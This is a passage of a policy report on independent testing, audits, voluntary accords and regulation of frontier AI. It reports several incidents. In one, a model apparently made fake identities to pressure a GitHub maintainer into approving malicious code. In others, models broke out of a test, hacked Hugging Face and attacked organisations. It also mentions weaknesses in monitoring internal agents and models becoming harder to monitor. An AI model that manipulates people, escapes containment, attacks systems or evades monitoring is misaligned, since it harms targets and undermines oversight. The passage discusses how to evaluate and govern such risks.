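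Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it began giving a METR team "employee-like" access in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms improve on those of the October review, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

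Reviews have also led to corrections. In March, METR read an unredacted revision of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR had also reviewed the February version, and it expected the public text to change to match the revision. In May, METR (2026) likewise expected Anthropic to update the section on automated research in another report. Companies that invite a reviewer seem willing to fix their documents, but it is harder to confirm that they have fixed a system. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

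The other limit is that developers choose whether to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR reported few important redactions. METR also lists Amazon as a past partner in such pilots, but it doesn't list xAI or any Chinese developer. A developer with something to hide can decline, and the public will then know less about it than about a competitor that took part and got a bad review.

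### What government institutes can do

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs researchers who used to work at leading developers and universities. It tests models for dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and tries to break the safeguards meant to stop people from using those skills.

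The institute can get deep access to a developer's systems. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. For these tests, it received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without their usual refusals, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor users' requests. Testers need the versions without refusals to tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is withholding it. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them.

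All of this rests on agreements with the companies. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot demand a model or block a release, and it does not certify any model as safe. Three of the four developers that had promised it early access in 2023 were slow to provide it, and the institute could do nothing but ask again. The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate", which gives it no firmer footing. (The European Union's AI Office is an exception, because it has legal powers over developers.)

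A government institute still has advantages over a charity. It can handle classified information about weapons, which a private evaluator usually cannot, and a developer that shuts it out offends a government that is also a customer. The institute could gain a good deal of influence without new powers if the British government refused to buy any model the institute had not tested, though the developer could still launch the model everywhere else.

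Testing can also go wrong. During a test by the British institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. But a government tester that let a model target members of the public would lose the trust of developers and voters, so a new institute needs secure facilities before it runs ambitious tests.

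### How one test could serve twelve countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings government testers together. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except the United States are middle powers by the definition used here, so the alliance's testers already know one another.

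The network mostly works on testing methods. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in how each team set up its tests could change the model's score. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. This work is slow, but any shared safety limit would depend on it.

Shared methods make mutual recognition possible, which could save developers time and money. Suppose each of twelve countries requires its own test, which takes four weeks and costs the developer $2 million. The twelve tests would cost $24 million and take nearly a year if run one after another. Running them at the same time would take four weeks, but twelve teams would need access to an unreleased model. If all twelve countries accept one test, the developer pays $2 million and only one team needs access. This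 lowers C in the earlier inequality without weakening the requirement.

The chemical industry has had a system like this since 1981. Under the OECD's rules on mutual acceptance of data, a safety study done in one member country counts in all the others if the laboratory followed the agreed test guidelines and its government inspects it for good practice. The OECD estimates that this saves more than €300 million a year. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. An AI alliance could likewise share test results and leave the decisions to each country. For example, Japan and Canada could rely on the same measurement of how much a model helps a novice make a virus, and still disagree about how much help is too much.

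Mutual recognition also creates a new weakness. If passing any one member's test lets a developer sell in all twelve countries, the developer will choose the member with the most lenient testers, and a mistake there affects every member. The alliance could prevent developers from choosing their testers by assigning testers itself, and could catch some mistakes by having a second institute repeat a few of the tests. No mutual recognition agreement exists for frontier models, and the network has no power to make one member accept another's result.

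### Paying auditors and insurers

Twelve governments may not find enough experts to check developers. METR already partners with the British institute and advises the EU's AI Office, so the same small group of specialists is helping both. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to require independent auditors or insurers would bring in private experts.

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that gives a failing result may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also lists the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. Accenture may still evaluate Anthropic rigorously, but a financial auditor with a similar side business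 would have to justify the arrangement.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator's scheme instead assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than evaluating a frontier model. But the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, which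 suggests that the false reports had more to do with incentives than with skill.

Insurers have a better incentive than auditors to check carefully, because they lose money when they are too generous. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. The insurer's expected annual cost is $20 million for the careless developer and $5 million for the careful one, so it can offer the careful developer a discount of up to $15 million. It will want to inspect both developers before accepting their claims about how careful they are.

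This works less well for the worst risks. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it has no reason to look harder for the larger danger. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are few for frontier AI. In 2025, some American insurers responded to this uncertainty by seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A rich developer can also go without cover unless a law requires it, which is why Bengio proposes making insurance compulsory. Insurance would probably do most to reduce frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records.

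An alliance could adopt the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a law. Developers that wanted government contracts would pay a fee into a common fund, and the alliance would choose the evaluator. The cost would be small. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, so examining eight developers that closely four times a year would need about seventeen full-time people. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $8.5 million a year, or about $700,000 per country if governments paid for it themselves. Finding qualified people would be harder than raising the money, and developers would still have to give them access.

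## What if the United States, China or the companies set the standards instead?

By early December 2026, six American companies had signed a safety accord with the White House, and three of them were planning a standards body of their own. China had founded an international AI organisation, which had 38 members by August. None of these efforts is known to include a pass mark for frontier models or a penalty for missing it. The table compares them with FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, because the companies are using it as a template.

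| Effort | Who writes the standard | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | The White House | Federal officials, if a developer gives them early access | Nothing in law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company leaders, with the White House | An auditor each company hires, and a committee of its own board | Public embarrassment |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Probably auditors that the body certifies | Not yet decided |
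| US-led coalition (proposed at the G7) | The United States and its allies | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member governments, led by China | No known checks | No known penalty |
| FINRA, for comparison | FINRA, under a federal agency | FINRA's examiners and the agency | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |

### The US government's order and accord

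In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government see frontier models before wider release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a much longer review period. By July, officials were negotiating with the companies over benchmarks and timelines for new models, and over who could use them in the United States and abroad. Access directly affects middle powers, because if Washington decides when foreigners can use a model, it can also stop a foreign institute from testing that model before launch.

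The administration briefly considered a stronger measure, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

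Each company promised to run "robust internal controls" on its models, give staff the authority to oversee them, hire an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Companies were already doing some of this, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

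Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, and no competitor sees the result. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). "Policing each other" describes INPO much better, since its members inspect one another's nuclear plants.

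According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. When asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Private lawsuits may matter more. If an auditor warns a board in writing and the board does nothing, shareholders or victims could use that warning in court.

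In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have a safety team, an external auditor and an announced roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

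Audits will therefore begin before there are shared standards to apply, and each company will write its own. Suppose one company sets a limit of 1% on the share of tests in which an AI agent may enter systems without permission, and another sets the limit at 5%. An agent that does so in 3% of tests would fail at the first company and pass at the second, even if both auditors were competent and honest. Such an audit can show whether a company follows its own rules, but customers cannot use it to compare companies.

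### The companies' standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a joint standards body when Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

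FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is also private, and the brokerage firms it regulates pay for it. But its power comes from federal law:

1. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA.
2. FINRA writes rules for its members, and most of them need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.
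3. FINRA's staff examine the firms and can demand their records.
4. If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.
5. A firm that FINRA has expelled can no longer do business with the public.

A broker that defies FINRA therefore risks nearly all its profit, so s, the share of profit at stake in the earlier inequality, is close to 1. The companies' plan copies the second step, but without the SEC, and perhaps part of the third. A developer that dislikes a rule could resign and go on selling the same model to the same customers.

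A company could also refuse to join a common standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea. He signed the accord two weeks later. The accord leaves Meta free to set its own minimum standards, which a common body might not, though Meta may have had other objections to the body.

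The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Demis Hassabis's 30-day review would begin as voluntary testing for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the review was shown to work, passing it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The companies can run the voluntary testing themselves, but they would need the government to make it a requirement.

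Copying FINRA's legal powers would not be enough to make the body trustworthy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies funding their own evaluators to banks paying for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by giving public representatives more seats on its board than industry representatives. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

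Bernard Madoff's fraud shows one reason to keep that role narrow. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage for years without uncovering the fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advisory business outside their jurisdiction. An AI body that reviewed only public releases could similarly miss a dangerous model a developer was using internally.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree on limits

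The companies also have a legal reason to want the government involved. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to delay their models, customers get fewer products and may pay more, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

A safety motive does not fully protect companies from antitrust law. A professional society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition, and the engineers could not make an exception for their own industry.

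On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, because rival executives can support the same policy without agreeing to anything. But even a weak case can make company lawyers wary of further joint meetings.

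Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each is right about a different kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share a method for measuring how much a model helps someone make a virus without a waiver, because each remains free to decide what to do with the result. A joint promise to hold back any model above a certain score is legally riskier, and a joint promise to stop training for six months is riskier still. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its assurance would not prevent customers from suing.

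Government supervision can provide stronger protection against antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court decided that antitrust law did not apply to New York Stock Exchange members' fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those commissions. A standards body without government oversight could not rely on that reasoning. The companies' plan is therefore legally weakest in setting common limits on releases, which is also where it would be most useful.

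Middle powers could avoid much of this problem. If twelve governments write a limit into their tenders and each developer decides separately whether to bid, the developers have not made an agreement with one another. Meetings like the one in Paris, where competitors discuss a text together, would need more care. This is one of the few ways in which foreign governments are better placed than the companies to set a limit.

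### The G7 proposal and the pressure to choose a camp

Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition at a closed-door lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains on 17 June. They wanted it to shape international rules and standards for AI, while Altman called for an international forum on testing (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The leaders made no binding commitments.

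Like a board based on the G7, this coalition would include the United States, which can regulate most frontier developers, but the US government would have to want limits. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. Allies would also have to accept American leadership, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to treat an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards.

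The United States already leads one AI grouping, Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative it launched in December 2025 with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The AI Opportunity Statement, another 2026 text, had 35. In a draft letter to those 35 countries, the State Department warned against "duplicative initiatives" and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". In August the letter was still undated and unsent, and it did not name China.

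Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and nine more joined within about a month. Its secretariat is in Shanghai, and Chinese state media say China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries.

WAICO competes with a middle-power alliance for members more than for developers. OpenAI gains nothing by seeking approval from an organisation led by a country where it is not allowed to operate. But a government that wants training and free models may find WAICO more useful than a group offering a safety standard. The Next Web reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads of Google's Gemma in 2026. A country that relies more on downloaded models buys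 less from the American companies that an alliance hopes to influence.

The Chinese government holds, under its doctrine of "digital sovereignty", that each country may choose its own path in AI. This makes it harder to agree on a common international test with consequences for failing, although a country that chooses to require a test is also exercising its sovereignty. The government is less permissive at home, where since 2023 it has required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register. That assessment focuses on the content the services produce, including political content.

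The American letter could seriously damage a middle-power alliance without mentioning it. Five of the six countries that founded Pax Silica with the United States, all but Israel, are in the group of twelve used earlier to estimate market size. They account for about two-fifths of the group's use of Claude.ai, and the EU has since signed too. If Washington told them that a foreign testing standard was duplicative, each would have to weigh support for the standard against access to chips. They could reduce the risk by calling their project a set of tests and keeping it separate from any new bloc. Tests from the international measurement network would be harder to portray as hostile because the United States was a founding member.

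### Will developers choose the weakest standard?

Developers can sign more than one text, and so far they have signed the ones that required little of them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but were not on the November list for Paris, while Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. Neither text has forced a developer to give up a profitable release, so the signatures are weak evidence of what a company would do if the alliance's standard were expensive to meet and the American one were not.

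In that case, a rival standard that was easier to meet would hurt the alliance mainly if buyers treated the two as equivalent. In the earlier example, twelve members that each supply 1.2% of a developer's profit put $432 million at risk, compared with a compliance cost of $300 million. Suppose four of them formally remain in the alliance, but their ministries accept a clean audit under the accord as sufficient. The other eight put only $288 million at risk, so the developer does better to ignore the alliance's standard.

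This has happened in finance. Before 2008, banks selling mortgage-backed bonds could ask several rating agencies for an opinion and hire the one that offered the best grade. Many investors relied on the grade without checking how the agency had reached it, and regulators accepted grades from all the leading agencies.

Competition between timber standards went better. Environmental groups and some companies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and the American paper industry soon started its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). SFI at first relied heavily on companies' own reports. Environmental campaigners criticised it as weak and trusted FSC instead. In 1999 the retailer Home Depot said it would give preference to certified wood. SFI later added outside audits and separated from the industry's trade association. The rivalry strengthened SFI, but many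 environmental groups still consider it weaker than FSC, and it covers more forest in North America.

The main difference was that campaigners told timber buyers which label was stricter, and a few large buyers acted on that information. An alliance could do the same for AI by specifying in its tenders which tests a certificate must cover.

A strict American standard would help the alliance. In the example, launching a month late could account for about $280 million of the $300 million cost. If the United States made Hassabis's 30-day review compulsory, developers would bear that cost anyway. Suppose the alliance ran its own tests during the same 30 days and they added $20 million. A developer that refused them would put $36 million at risk in a single member country that supplied 1.2% of its profit, so even one country could make the tests worth accepting. But this works only if Washington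 lets foreign testers see the model during the review, and the July talks on access suggest that it may want to decide that case by case.

#### Supplying the tests

Middle powers could also influence the American standards from within, because those standards still leave most details undecided. The accord requires controls and audits but lets the companies decide what counts as adequate, and the companies' own body would need criteria before it could certify an auditor. Good criteria are hard to write because, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, benchmarks become too easy as models improve, test results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate can become outdated when the model changes.

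It proposes separating the writing of safety specifications from the testing of models. Money from outside the industry would fund all the work on specifications, while companies would pay for shared testing tools. Governments with capable testing institutes could supply some of the outside money and many of the specifications. For example, the British institute already has methods for testing safeguards against biological misuse, and an American auditor could use them without the United States joining any alliance.

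This would give middle powers influence over how companies measure danger, but not over how much danger is acceptable or what happens to a model that exceeds the limit. American officials and companies would still decide both for releases in the United States. To influence the limit and the consequences of exceeding it, an alliance would need its purchasing conditions, which it could apply to the same test results.

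Standards are most likely to converge if the tests are ready when auditors need them, a few large buyers insist on them, and the US government sees them as technical help. A serious accident could speed up convergence by making the companies' own minimum standards look inadequate. The weakest standard is more likely to win if members accept any certificate, or if the United States makes them choose between a foreign test and American chips. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to write their minimum standards. A dozen pages of audit criteria published before then would probably influence those standards more than a complete standard published a year later.

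## What does regulation add as a backstop?

Most of the voluntary programmes that changed how companies behaved, such as ISO 14001 and INPO, were backed by a law. A backstop is a binding rule that applies, or that a legislature will pass, if voluntary action falls short. An alliance could rely on a law already in force, a credible threat of a new law, or general law that covers every business.

When a law is already in force, a standard can show companies how to comply, and a company gains little by ignoring the standard. The threat of legislation can also work, but it weakens when legislators lose interest. General law can back a standard without new legislation, because most countries already have rules against deceiving customers or carelessly injuring people.

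In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. It usually cannot fine the company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Under EU consumer law, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this was likely to affect what they bought.

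These rules penalise precise promises more than vague ones, so a cautious company lawyer will prefer vague wording. An alliance could avoid this problem by writing the commitments itself and allowing only developers that accept the full text to advertise that they follow it.

Liability law is also getting stricter in Europe. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless, so a developer could follow a standard and still have to pay damages. But victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

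### What the threat of a law is worth

In the inequality for a company's decision to comply, Δp·K is the value of making a costly law less likely. Suppose a law would cost a developer $1 billion. If joining a standard cuts the chance of that law from 0.5 to 0.2, that reduction is worth up to $300 million to the developer. This would cover the compliance cost in the earlier example, even if no country threatened to close its market. But if the chance of the law was only 0.05 to begin with, the reduction is worth at most $50 million, because the chance cannot fall below zero.

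The developer may gain much less than these maximums, because the chance of a law depends on what the whole industry does. Suppose the chance falls by 0.3 if all five leading developers join and by 0.27 if only four do. The fifth developer's decision then changes the chance by only 0.03, which is worth $30 million to it, so it will prefer to let the others pay. Legislators could prevent this by promising to act unless every developer joins, or by writing a law that exempts developers that join.

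K also varies between companies. In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for governments to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to block any that posed an unacceptable risk (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). A developer that already pays for such tests would lose little from a law that made its competitors pay too, and might gain. The threat of that law most affects the developers that test least, which are also the hardest to attract to a voluntary standard.

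Two economists, Segerson and Miceli (1998), modelled this kind of bargaining in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* A regulator and a polluter negotiate, and both know that the legislature may impose a law if they fail to agree. An invented example shows how it works:

- A law would cost the company $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm, and has a 50% chance of passing. The company will accept any agreement that costs it less than $500 million.
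- Voluntary measures are more flexible, so each dollar the company spends on them prevents $4 of harm. Counting the company's costs as well as the harm prevented, society does at least as well as by waiting for the law if the company spends $333 million or more.
- Both sides therefore gain from any agreement that costs between $333 million and $500 million. The side with more bargaining power will get a figure closer to the one it prefers.

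At $500 million, the agreement prevents $2 billion of harm, compared with an expected $1.5 billion from waiting for the law. At $333 million, it prevents only $1.3 billion. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could improve or reduce environmental protection, depending on bargaining power and the strength of the threat of legislation.

If the law had only a 5% chance of passing, the two sides would still reach an agreement, but the company would spend just $33 million to $50 million. A weak threat can therefore produce an agreement that changes very little. This is one way to understand the White House accord, which developers signed on the day President Trump promised not to support restrictions on AI.

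### When a weak standard keeps out a stronger law

The model assumes that the government knows what an agreement is worth and that the company keeps to it. If legislators overestimate a weak standard, they may drop a law that would have prevented much more harm. Suppose a standard prevents only $100 million of harm, but enough legislators overestimate it that the same law's chance of preventing $3 billion of harm falls from 50% to 20%. Even if the law replaces the standard when it passes, the expected harm prevented falls from $1.5 billion to about $0.7 billion. The standard would have to prevent more than $1.1 billion of harm by itself to make up the difference.

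In 1998 European carmakers postponed a law by promising the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The Commission said it would propose legislation if they failed. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU adopted a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, with a fine for every gram above it, and by 2015 the average had fallen to about 120.

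Fuel prices and national car taxes also changed, so the law was not the only cause. The official figures came from laboratory tests, and the gap between those tests and real driving grew a great deal, so actual emissions fell by less than reported. But the carmakers met the legal limit after missing the voluntary target. The EU could tell that the voluntary promise had failed because the promise included a number and a date. The Paris Call has neither, so its signatories could disagree indefinitely about whether it had failed.

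### Inspections matter more than explicit threats

The United States has tested self-policing on thousands of companies that also faced ordinary regulation. Since the mid-1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, fix them and promise to prevent them from happening again. The agency waives 75% of the punitive part of the fine, or all of it if the company found the violation through systematic checks.

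*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which companies followed through on commitments to regulate themselves, using records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to improve if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to improve if they had a poor compliance record or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

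The result for explicit threats complicates the case for a backstop. Short and Toffel argue that a threat can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Alternatively, the companies that needed a threat may have been less willing from the start. Regulators do not choose whom to inspect or threaten at random, so the study cannot fully separate these explanations. Either way, a threat that brings in reluctant companies also increases the need for inspections.

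Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement. Their results probably make voluntary AI standards look better than they are, because the factories they studied already had detailed legal limits and regular visits from inspectors. Frontier developers have few such limits, and most outsiders who check them do so at the developers' invitation.

### The EU's code of practice

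The European Union has the most developed backstop for frontier AI. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice showing how companies could meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

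According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission mainly monitors whether companies that sign the code follow it. A company that does not sign must show that its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw at any time and would then be in the same position as a company that never signed.

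This is a clever way to make joining easier. Following the code may take a developer less effort than defending its own alternative to officials, even if both meet the Act. Signing can also help a developer that faces a fine. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must consider the provider's commitments under the code when it sets the amount, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

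The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must satisfy the transparency and copyright rules in other ways. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

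Regulation can impose an obligation where a company has not kept a voluntary promise. Mistral never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it signed the EU's code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk. If the earlier estimate of the computing power used to train Large 4 is right, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and Mistral now has to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a framework that covers it, though the public may see only a summary.

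#### What the Commission has enforced

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also order a company to take a model off the market, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. The rules become enforceable only in 2027 for models that were on sale before the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

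The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

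In a more serious case, OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had said that one of its models attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies published some information voluntarily, but the AI Office found it insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

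In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can fine a company that withholds the information or gives a misleading answer, which is a clear advantage of a law over a voluntary standard. METR can only ask again if a company would rather not answer.

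*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that, by early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined any developer under these rules.

The Commission may have trouble proving a violation because the Act exempts research activities, and legal experts questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that officials may instead treat such incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the experts are right, the law leaves out some of developers' most dangerous work. The Paris Call's promise on shutdown mechanisms explicitly covers training and internal use, so in this respect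 a voluntary text goes further than the law.

The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about twice the number estimated earlier for close checks on eight developers, so it is a reasonable start if the staff have little else to do. But Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results.

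The main delays to the AI Act affect its rules for high-risk AI. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules*. Critics can fairly say that the EU has repeatedly softened its timetable, but the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, have so far kept their original dates.

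### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These duties apply only to developers with both annual revenue above $500 million and a model above the law's computing threshold. If such a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

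California lets developers decide how strict their frameworks are. OpenAI could legally loosen its rules again if it explained the change and then followed the new rules. The law still helps outsiders, because a developer can no longer legally leave an old framework on its website while ignoring it.

SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its own developer also count. An incident in which a model hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to make a developer accept a delay costing $300 million. The law also doesn't require outside testing.

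Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals for stronger federal rules that members of Congress had in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Law or proposal | Status | What distinguishes it | Could officials block a model? |
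|---|---|---|---|
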